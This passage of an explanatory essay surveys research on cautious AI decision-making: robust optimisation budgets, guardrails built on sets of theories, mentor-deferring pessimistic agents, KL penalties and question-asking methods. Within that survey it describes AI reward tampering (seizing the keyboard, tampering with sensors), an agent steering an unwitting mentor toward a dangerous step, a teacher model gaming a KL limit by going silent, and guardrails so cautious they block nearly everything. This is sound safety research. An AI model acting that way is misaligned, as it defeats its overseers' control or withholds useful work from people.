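Independent errors partly cancel, so the required budget, Γ, grows with the square root of n. To keep the chance below 1%, Γ must be about 9.6 when n is 10, but only about 30 when n is 100 and 303 when n is 10,000.

In one of their examples, a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit, and each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its estimate. The best load is worth 5,592 if the planner ignores the uncertainty and 5,283 if the planner allows for every item being at its heaviest, a loss of 5.5%. With a budget of 36.8, the best load is worth 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, and by a tighter version of the bound, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57%.

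The uncertain numbers in an objective could be its feature weights. Suppose a plan changes 100 features by one unit each, and each weight may be off by up to 1. Protecting against every weight taking its worst value at once subtracts 100 from the plan's estimated score. With a budget of 30.3, only 30.3 is subtracted, and the resulting bound still holds with 99% probability. Even a budget of 1 lets any single weight take its worst value, so Alice's robot would still treat lava as dangerous.

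The weak point is the assumption of independence. If the designer misjudged all 100 weights for the same reason, they could all be too high, and the loss could exceed the budget half the time.

### Measured trade-offs

Two recent studies report how harm and usefulness change with the size of a set. Their sets contain possible outcomes or theories about the world, not objectives, but the worst-case reasoning is similar.

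*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) simulates an AI that chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option has some of ten features, and its average reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the run, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. A guardrail considers a set of theories about which features are on the list, and blocks an option if any of them gives too high a chance of an explosion. To build the set, the guardrail ranks the 1,024 possible lists by posterior probability. It keeps a list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that list and all those ranked above it, so a smaller α gives a larger set.

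Over 10,000 runs, the guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. Blocking less earned more reward until the guardrail tolerated a 10% risk per choice, when early explosions began to reduce the reward. At middle values of α, the results resembled those of a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

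Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays in the set throughout with 95% probability if α is less than 5% of that theory's prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below about 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail blocks nearly everything. With larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate of the danger was still usually at least as high as the true danger, which is better than the guarantee suggests. But this good overall rate came from the less dangerous options, where a margin matters least. For options with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low.

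Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, had an AI choose what to do after a chest X-ray. The AI forms a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, then takes the action with the highest worst-case score over that set. The researchers used these scores, which they drew up with help from an AI:

| Diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
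|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

A larger set makes this AI do more. If the set contains only "normal", the AI takes no action. If it contains all four diagnoses, the AI orders more tests, which score at least 4 whatever the patient has. An AI that maximised its average score took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. The worst-case AI, with sets designed to contain the right diagnosis for 98% of patients, took no action for fewer than 10% of COVID-19 patients, and its average score was less than 5% lower.

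The same study tested film recommendations, where recommending nothing scores 0 and recommending a bad film scores below 0, so a larger set makes the AI recommend less. With 95% sets, the AI recommended 75% fewer of the films that users would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, and its average score fell by 15%. This loss isn't directly comparable with the one in the X-ray task, because the sets' levels differ. A good middle option can keep the loss small, as in the X-ray task, where the option of more tests raises the best guaranteed score from 2 to 4 when all four diagnoses are possible.

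The coverage in these tests is an average over patients. A method that includes the right diagnosis for 98% of them could miss it for everyone with a condition that affects 2%. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each condition to future work.

A safety margin can even improve results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) trained controllers on recorded data and found that their running costs fell steadily as the radius of the uncertainty set grew to a tuned value. The paper attributes the improvement to better performance when conditions differ from those in the data. A loss calculated from the AI's own posterior, like the 4.19 points between Bold and Careful, can therefore be too high if the posterior is overconfident.

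Keeping the reference policy can also mean accepting a lower return. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 rewards at random from a set based on the true features and measured each policy's average return. The reference policy had the lowest average at every correlation they tried in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

### When the right objective is missing

All these calculations assume that the right objective is on the designer's list. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, a set with 97% of the posterior has about an 87% chance of containing it, and increasing the level to 100% raises that chance only to 90%.

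*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that leave out some of the things people value. In its example, people value the sum of four qualities of a video site: ad revenue, engagement, content diversity and community health. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so each further unit of a quality uses more of the site's capacity than the last. The AI's objective includes only ad revenue and engagement.

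Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and community health start at 6.4 each, and nothing can fall below 0. The true total starts at 18.8. As the AI shifts capacity towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's search settles on a final state, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could take a little more from it to raise a listed quality.

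The harm has no limit if an omitted quality can fall far enough and if moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse for people. Diminishing returns to each quality can produce the second condition. That condition fails if giving up a unit of community health always yields a unit of revenue that people value equally, because the total value then stays the same however far the AI goes.

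A longer list of objectives doesn't help if they all omit the same quality. The lowest score over a finite set of such objectives still rises with every quality they include and doesn't depend on the one they omit, so the proof also applies to an AI that uses maximin. The AI could guard against 1,000 weightings of revenue and engagement and still reduce community health to zero. Its guaranteed score would be correct for every objective on the list but wouldn't limit the harm to the community.

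Including an objective that closely resembles the right one may not be enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the stated reward differs from the true one only by adding a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the AI then has to wait about 1,000 time steps for another chance, while staying in the intermediate state gives 5 per time step. The AI will stay in that state and never reach the goal.

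If the designer measures every score relative to doing nothing, then doing nothing is safe even when the set is missing objectives, because it scores 0 on every objective, listed or not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result. In the worst case, an AI could sacrifice an enormous amount of an omitted quality for a tiny gain in a listed one, so the best result people can guarantee is a gain of 0, which they get by switching the AI off immediately.

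### The cost of doing nothing

A gain of 0 over doing nothing is still harmful when doing nothing is harmful, as it often is in medicine. *First, do NOHARM*, published in 2025, tested AI recommendations on cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An AI whose baseline is giving no advice wouldn't count failing to recommend a needed test as a loss, because the baseline omits the test too.

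*IatroBench* (2026) scored clinical answers from six language models separately for harm from omissions and harm from statements. The models' average scores for omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for statements. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Claude Opus for statements (0.09 against 0.16) but higher for omissions (1.13 against 0.79), as one would expect if it was more cautious. Caution can't explain all the omissions, though, since Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both measures, with 2.28 for omissions and 0.60 for statements. Opus graded all the answers, including its own.

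Measuring from inaction can also hide a situation that is getting worse. Suppose that without intervention, the situation will get 5 points worse under u1, u2 and u3 and stay the same under u4. If inaction is the baseline, Nothing still scores 0. If the designer measures from today's state instead, the lowest scores are −7 for Bold, −4 for Careful and −5 for Nothing, so maximin picks Careful. But Turner and colleagues found that with this baseline, the AI may interfere with changes that other people make.

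An operator may also replace an AI that does too little with a less cautious one. If the chance of replacement by a system that picks Bold is above 20%, the overall chance of harm is higher than if the AI had picked Careful, because 20% of Bold's 15% chance of harm is 3%, the same as Careful's. For average harm, the break-even chance of replacement is only about 7%. Neither medical benchmark measures how often operators make such a switch, so a designer would have to estimate it.

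### Cheaper margins

A safety margin sacrifices less performance if designers remove objectives that no one could plausibly hold. Bertsimas and Sim's budget does this by excluding cases in which everything goes wrong at once. Liu and colleagues do it by assuming that the reward depends only on known features. How far designers can rely on such a restriction depends on how much they trust the reason for it.

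The designer can also use a wide set of objectives but allow small losses. If a loss of up to 1 point is acceptable under any objective, the AI can consider all four and still choose Careful, whose average is 2.39. Shrinking an action isn't enough without this allowance, because a tenth of Bold would still lose 0.6 points under u4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider limits on what the AI may change. If it must leave unchanged every quality that people left out of its objective, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. But on the video site, this would leave the AI nothing to do, because revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining capacity allows. The AI would also have to know which qualities people had left out, and they acknowledge that this is difficult when the list is long and unknown.

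The other remedy lets the AI trade qualities off, but only in small steps and without waste. People list the qualities for which a little more capacity would currently add the most value. At the start those are revenue and engagement, where extra capacity is worth about twice as much as in the other two. Small steps then raise the true total until all four qualities reach 5. People must then stop the AI or give it a new objective. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

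A designer can also reserve the widest set for choices that people can't undo. Suppose an AI faces 100 choices, all with the scores in the example, and people can reverse 95 of them after a tenth of any harm has occurred. If the AI picks Bold for those 95 and Nothing for the other five, it averages about 6.6 points per choice, about 5% less than if it always picked Bold. Any permanent harm is limited to the tenth that occurs before people step in. If the designer applied the widest set to every choice, the average would be 0.

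This depends on people noticing the harm, and they are least likely to notice harm to qualities that nobody measures. Many small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Sometimes waiting is itself irreversible, as it may be for a patient with untreated pneumonia. The designer then also has to test inaction against the widest set, using scores that count the harm of waiting. With the X-ray scores, the AI would order more tests.

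## A worst-case agent that defers to a mentor

When neither acting nor waiting looks safe, an AI can hand the decision to a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design such an agent and prove several theorems about it. Their candidate set contains *world-models* instead of bare objectives. A world-model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after each action. The agent receives a reward from 0 to 1 at every step and has to learn from experience what produces it, so its uncertainty about the objective is part of its uncertainty about the world. Like the economists' models, the world-models share a unit and a zero point.

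In one of their examples, an operator in Oxford types in the agent's reward. One world-model ties the reward to how satisfied the operators are, and another ties it to which keys someone presses. Both fit every reward so far. Suppose the agent gives them these probabilities and values:

| | Keys (70%) | Satisfaction (30%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
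| Seize the keyboard | 1 | 0.05 | 0.715 | 0.05 |

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent using averaging would seize the keyboard, while one using maximin would do the job. They don't claim to have proved that their agent would behave this way.

### How the agent decides

At every step, the agent adds world-models to a credible region, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then applies maximin, choosing the policy whose lowest average future reward across those models is highest. That lowest average is the policy's *pessimistic value*. In the keyboard example, a β of 60% keeps only the first model, so the agent seizes the keyboard, while a β of 80% keeps both.

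The agent then decides whether to let a *mentor* choose the action. The mentor can be a human or an existing policy that people trust. The agent draws one world-model at random from its posterior, along with one model of how the mentor behaves, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were right. It defers if this value exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor's value under the sampled models is 0.8, the agent's best pessimistic value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 15%. Without a mentor, the agent might never learn about options it is too cautious to try.

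The agent also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is zero. This happens if, for every policy, some model in the set predicts no reward from then on. Maximin can't rank the policies then, because they all have a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter require the real rewards to stay above a small positive number, so when the mentor acts and the reward continues, the agent can discard any model that predicted with certainty that it would stop.

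### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true one and that its list of mentor-models includes the mentor's real policy. Both lists can be infinite. They prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. With probability at least

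1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

the agent never causes such an event by itself, at any point in its life. Either the mentor takes the action that first causes it, or it never happens. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c depends on how hard the event is to describe. Designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough for a computer to detect within the limits on time and memory that the designers set for the world-models.

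Suppose the event is the release of a poisonous gas. The agent's list then contains a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the release and predicts zero reward forever afterward. The number c is the copy's prior probability divided by the true model's. Until a release happens, both models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at c.

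If the copy is in the candidate set, any policy that releases the gas immediately has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does not release the gas itself. It picks another policy if one has a positive value, and otherwise it defers to the mentor.

The models outside the set have a combined probability below 1 − β, so the copy is in the set whenever its probability is higher than that. Misleading data could still push down the probability of the true model, and the copy's with it. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to w/k or lower is at most 1/k. Setting k to c·w/(1 − β) gives the bound.

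The product c·w is the copy's prior probability. If this probability is one in a million, 99% assurance requires 1 − β to be 0.01 × 10^−6, so β must be 1 − 10^−8. The agent can then ignore only one part in a hundred million of its posterior.

Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period before the agent starts can raise w. But it can't raise c, because the copy fits the mentor's record as well as the true model does. If every extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability, an event that takes 20 bits to specify has a c of about one in a million. An event that takes 40 bits needs a β of about 1 − 10^−14, even if the agent is otherwise almost certain how the world works.

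The theorem covers only actions that cause the event immediately. Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020, AI Alignment Forum) replies that taking an action that will probably lead to a disaster later is itself an event, so the theorem covers it too. However, this event may be harder to describe than the disaster itself, in which case it would require a larger β.

### A mentor who flips a coin

An agent that only copied its mentor would be safe in the same sense, but Cohen and Hutter use a small example to show that theirs can do better. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

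An observer of the choices would therefore eventually become 99% sure that the coin was biased. If the main theorem covers this event and β is close to 1, the mentor will usually make the choice that convinces the observer, after the agent has brought the record close to that point. This is harmless with coins, but the same theorem would allow an agent to create a dangerous situation in which an unsuspecting mentor takes the last step.

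For complicated environments, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument that the agent would outperform a human. They think people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that an agent with a β of 99% could use them. This argument is much weaker at the values of β that the safety theorem requires. With a β of 1 − 10^−8, the chance that a pattern is false may have to be almost a million times smaller before the agent relies on it.

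### Whether a safe agent would ever act

michaelcohen is unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of β that people could trust. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, writes that an agent with a β high enough to be safe may end up always deferring. Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem that deferrals fade to zero for any fixed β. But the theorem gives no deadline, so the agent could defer for longer than anyone would keep it running.

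Suppose the agent assigns a prior probability of 99% to the true world-model and 10^−8 to each of a million others. Each of the others predicts that all reward will end at a different step, whatever anyone does. The set contains only the true model if β is 95%, but it contains every model the agent hasn't yet disproved if β is 1 − 10^−8. With the higher β, some model in the set predicts zero reward for every option at each of the first million steps, so the mentor has to decide. At one decision a minute, day and night, the mentor would be making decisions for almost two years.

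The agent defers here because of events whose only new feature is the step number. A high β makes it treat harmless new events like dangerous ones, since its evidence doesn't let it tell them apart.

Cohen and Hutter say they would have liked to prove finite bounds, but they note that no algorithm can have bounded regret in every possible environment. Some environments contain traps, where one wrong action causes a permanent loss.

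The assumption that the true world-model is on the list is also hard to satisfy in practice. The assumption is mild if the list includes every model a computer could run, but then the agent needs far more computation than any real machine has. A practical system would use a much shorter list, which would still need to include the copies that the proof relies on. Five neural networks trained on the same data are unlikely to include one that predicts zero reward after a particular disaster that has never happened.

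michaelcohen suggests approximating the minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. In *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, a team that Cohen mentored describes a different approximation. Their agent keeps a distribution over how good each action is and chooses by a low quantile of it, such as the value that it has only a small chance of falling below. They tested it in a small grid world with cliffs around the edge, where falling meant zero reward forever. The agent never fell, eventually stopped asking for help and did better than its mentor. But the mentor moved at random among safe actions, so it was easy to beat, and a small grid holds few surprises.

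### Imitating only when the models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a cautious agent that imitates a human demonstrator instead of trying to outperform them. Its candidate set contains models of the demonstrator. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to the demonstrator taking it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one model expects the demonstrator to go left with probability 70% and right with probability 30%, and another gives each direction 50%, the imitator goes left with probability 50%, right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%.

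Events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator made every decision provably remain unlikely under the imitator, with a bound on how much likelier they can become. The cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking the demonstrator also provably have a finite sum over all time. Asking therefore becomes increasingly rare, though the total number of questions can still grow without limit.

In a simulated test, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The true demonstrator was among its models, so the test doesn't show what happens when it isn't.

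### Why staying close to an ordinary imitator can fail

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies the cautious imitator to the KL penalties that developers use to keep language models close to a reference policy. The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict human text, not a human. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out simple behaviour that people would never show, and an AI seeking reward can exploit this.

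Suppose that after some unprecedented event, the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance to the hypothesis that the human will maximise the AI's reward from then on. An AI that does exactly this has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. More training data offers little protection, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

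One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model from 2023. The AI played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. When the KL divergence from the original model was limited to 20 over the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's conversations better 89% of the time when the limit was 20 and 85% of the time when it was 10.

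A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student, so the AI probably strayed from human behaviour even though it stayed close to the predictor. The experiment shows that such an AI can exploit simple behaviour, but the models were too weak to test the prediction that a more capable one would escape human control.

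Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the AI's divergence from the cautious imitator instead. If the true model of the human is in the imitator's set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. The AI therefore diverges from the human no more than it diverges from the imitator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the human. The AI may not take an action if even one model in the set gives it zero probability. Sometimes this leaves no acceptable action, and the AI has to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues see ensembles as a possible step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to endorse them without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

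### Bounding harm directly

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested with exploding options uses the same kind of set to limit harm instead of maximising reward. They compare the set to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows who. If the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, it is also safe enough under the right theory.

As with the keyboard, a theory about actual harm and a theory about harm recorded by sensors make the same predictions until someone tampers with the sensors. A wide enough set contains both, so if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as dangerous. In the experiment, the run ended when the guardrail blocked every option. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who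 demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit this excessive caution.

Researchers have since studied how much help such an agent needs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* shows that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's theorem, which assumes a list containing the truth and sets no deadline. The paper also gives an algorithm whose rate of asking and regret both approach zero as the time available grows, provided the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn safely and effectively when some errors are permanent.

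In both papers, the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. It then asks the mentor fewer questions, but it has to judge similarity well. A robot that mistakes lava for grass would apply the mentor's advice about grass to the lava without asking.

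## Asking humans questions to shrink the set

A mentor who takes over a decision helps with that one decision, while a person's answer to a question about what they want can remove a candidate objective and so affect later decisions too. How much the answer helps depends on which objective it removes, as the table shows for the example with Bold, Careful and Nothing.

| Objectives ruled out | Objectives left | Best guaranteed gain | Maximin picks |
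|---|---|---|---|
| None | u1, u2, u3, u4 | 0 | Nothing |
| u2 | u1, u3, u4 | 0 | Nothing |
| u3 | u1, u2, u4 | 0 | Nothing |
| u4 | u1, u2, u3 | 1 | Careful |
| u3 and u4 | u1, u2 | 4 | Bold |

An answer that only tells u1 from u2 changes nothing, because u4 stays in the set either way.

Suppose the AI can ask whether u4 is right and whether u3 is right, and the person always answers correctly. Asking only about u4 raises the AI's average score over the posterior from 0 to 2.42, because it then picks Careful unless u4 is right. Asking about both raises the average to 7.12, as much as it would get if it knew the correct objective. The AI still can't tell u1 from u2, but Bold is the best policy under both.

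A useful question is therefore about the objectives that keep the AI cautious, even if they are improbable. u1 and u2 together have 85% of the posterior weight, so an AI that asked about its largest uncertainty would try to distinguish between them and learn nothing it could use. An answer that confirmed u1 would let it pick Bold immediately, but people can seldom confirm a complete objective.

### Questions about the rewards that matter

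Regan and Boutilier, who compared maximin with minimax regret in an experiment, also studied which questions to ask. The AI asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint between its lower and upper bounds, so either answer halves the range.

Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to choose between options instead of putting a number on the reward. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. The AI can ask whether a person would rather have a given outcome for sure or a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. If the person prefers the guaranteed outcome, it is worth at least 6.

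They tried two ways of picking which reward to ask about. The simpler one picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often a policy collects that reward, both for the AI's current policy and for the rival policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case. It then picks the reward with the largest result. A reward with a range of 10 that a policy collects 0.1 times on average scores 1, while a reward with a range of 2 that it collects three times scores 6. If neither policy collects a reward, asking about it won't reduce the largest regret.

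In the experiment's random problems, which had 50 unknown rewards each, an AI that used minimax regret and weighted questions reached a maximum regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its starting value. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. The weighted method asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few, enough to narrow a range to 1/256 of its original width.

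A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. There were 900 combinations of state and action, but the rewards had a known structure, so one answer gave information about many combinations. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. An AI that used maximin, and weighted its questions about combinations by how often its own policy visited them, asked about 68% of the combinations and did worse.

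In the random problems, the minimax-regret AI with weighted questions also had a higher worst-case score than either maximin AI, except at the very beginning. This is surprising because maximin is designed to maximise that score. Given the same answers, a maximin policy would have scored at least as well in the worst case, so the minimax-regret AI must have asked better questions. An AI can therefore choose its questions by regret and its actions by maximin.

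### Comparisons and information gain

Many methods ask people to compare two examples of behaviour instead of judging one reward. Sadigh and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), had people compare pairs of simulated car journeys. Their method chooses each pair by *volume removal*. It calculates how much probability each of the two possible answers would remove from the candidate rewards, then picks the pair for which the smaller amount is largest.

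*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al., 2019) identifies a flaw in this rule when people's answers follow the Boltzmann model. Suppose the AI shows the person the same journey twice. Under every candidate, each answer has a probability of 1/2, so either answer halves every candidate's weight and appears to remove half the total. No question can guarantee removing more than half, so the rule ranks this useless question as high as any other.

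*Information gain* avoids the problem by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person. It is

[uncertainty about the answer] − [average uncertainty about the answer if the AI knew the true objective].

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. An answer equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and one the AI can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. When the two journeys are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. Under this rule, the AI also tends to avoid asking about comparisons that people find difficult, because their answers would be close to random even if the AI knew what they wanted.

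An AI that chooses questions by information gain can still choose one that doesn't help it act. Suppose one question separates u1 from u2, and a person whose objective is u3 or u4 is equally likely to give either answer. That question gains about 0.76 bits but can't change the maximin choice. Asking whether u4 is right can change it, but gains only about 0.19 bits because the AI already expects the answer to be no.

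Language models make it possible to ask such questions in ordinary words. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's predictions to estimate the information gain of possible questions, and asks the one with the highest estimate. It did substantially better than prompting the model directly, both at 20 questions and at working out users' preferences. Those tests measured whether the AI found the right answer, not whether a cautious AI could act sooner. If a language model also writes the list of candidate objectives, it can't choose a question to test an objective it left out.

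### Choosing between flawed reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies information gain to the method that treats a designer's written reward as evidence. In its example, a designer building an assistant that buys flights would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later buys a cheaper overnight flight.

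The assistant can't tell from the best flight in training how she would weigh price against flying overnight. It therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay extra to fly by day.

The method learns more from comparing reward functions in pairs than from having the designer pick only the best one, because the pairs also show how the other options rank. With three reward functions, picking the best has three possible results. Comparing them in pairs can reveal the full order, which has six possibilities.

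Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on choices among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. Most tests used a million candidate rewards. In one test with 10,000 candidates, as few as five answers to small, random questions led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method did. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results considerably. Building each question one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions and took much less computation.

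Two reward functions may differ in so many ways that a designer can't say which is better. The researchers therefore also let the designer set the weight of one or a few features while the others stay fixed. In a graphical version, she could move a slider and watch the behaviour change. The researchers did not test this with real designers, so the experiments don't show how accurately people would answer.

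Like the original method, this one can't learn about a feature missing from the training environment, such as Alice's lava, unless someone adds it to the maps or asks Alice about it directly.

### Where the current plan could go most wrong

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) choose questions by how badly the AI's current policy might do. A person who puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the middle, above a cup, or just somewhere on the table. The robot should ask about a table layout where these explanations lead to very different placements.

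The method works as follows:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, and find the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For each possible starting state, calculate that policy's regret under every sampled reward.
3. Find the regret that the policy stays at or below with 95% probability.
4. Ask the person what to do in the state where this figure is highest.
5. Update the posterior and repeat until the highest figure is below a chosen limit.

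A test in a small grid shows how choosing questions by risk differs from asking where the AI is least sure what to do. Every route from the grid's right-hand side crosses a blue cell. Using uncertainty about actions, the AI asked for a second demonstration beside a blue cell, but the answer could not help it avoid blue. Using risk, it asked for one beside a yellow cell, where the choice of route mattered.

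On a grid with sparse rewards, random questions required 3.45 times more demonstrations than risk-based ones to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01. In another test, the AI showed its own behaviour and a person marked the good and bad parts. The AI learned more from each question when a method based on information gain was used, but that method took about 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-based method. A person might prefer the quicker method even if they had to answer a few more questions.

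Measuring regret at the 95% level can leave out the objective that matters most to a cautious AI. In the four-objective example, u1 is the most probable, so the AI's policy is Bold. Bold's regret is 0 under u1 and u2, 3 under u3 and 6 under u4, so its regret at the 95% level is 3. If an answer rules out u3, the probability of u1 or u2 rises to about 97% and the regret at that level falls to 0. The AI then stops asking, even though u4 is still possible. A designer who wants to guard against u4 has to raise the level to 99% or use the maximum regret.

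### When the AI doesn't know the world either

All these methods can go wrong if the AI misunderstands what its options lead to. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to treasure. The expert may prefer the carrot, or may think the treasure is too hard to reach. The AI has to explore the paths before it can interpret the advice.

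Their method estimates the feasible reward set and aims to meet two requirements. The estimated set must contain a close match for every reward that truly explains the expert's advice, so that the AI doesn't lose the right objective. Each reward in the estimated set must also be close to one of those true explanations, so that the set isn't needlessly large. Two rewards are close if a policy that is best for one does nearly as well as possible under the other.

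At each stage, the AI explores where it expects to reduce its remaining error the most, and ignores policies that are clearly not the best under any plausible reward. In the test with four paths, it needed about 10,800 samples to reach a fairly loose target, compared with 17,800 for random exploration. On three simpler problems, the two methods did about equally well.

Each sample includes a recommendation from the expert, so a human would have to give thousands of answers. The theoretical upper limit on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples that limit. These results are more relevant to an AI that learns from an existing program than to one that asks a person questions.

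### Asking permission for side effects

People can answer some questions, such as whether a robot may walk on a carpet, much more easily than they can judge rewards. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study a robot that must turn off a switch across an office. It could cross a carpet, move boxes or open a door, but it doesn't know which of these the owner minds.

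With ten such features, each of which the robot may or may not be allowed to change, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of rules. Each answer from the owner halves the number that remain. The robot treats a change as forbidden until the owner permits it, as a worst-case AI would if every set of rules were a candidate objective. It works out its best plan for each combination of permissions and asks only about features that at least one of those plans would change, so it never asks about a box that isn't in the way of any good route.

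If the robot can ask only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not asking a different question. Suppose a route known to be safe takes 12 minutes, a route across the carpet takes 5 and a route that moves a box takes 8. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst result is that crossing the carpet is forbidden but moving the box is allowed, so asking about the box would have saved 4 minutes. If it asks about the box, it could miss a saving of 7 minutes, so it asks about the carpet.

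In 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. It had little advantage over simpler methods when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, or about nearly all of them. Its advantage was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten might matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that shortcuts in choosing the question can waste the owner's time but don't make the robot less safe, because it still changes only what the owner has permitted.

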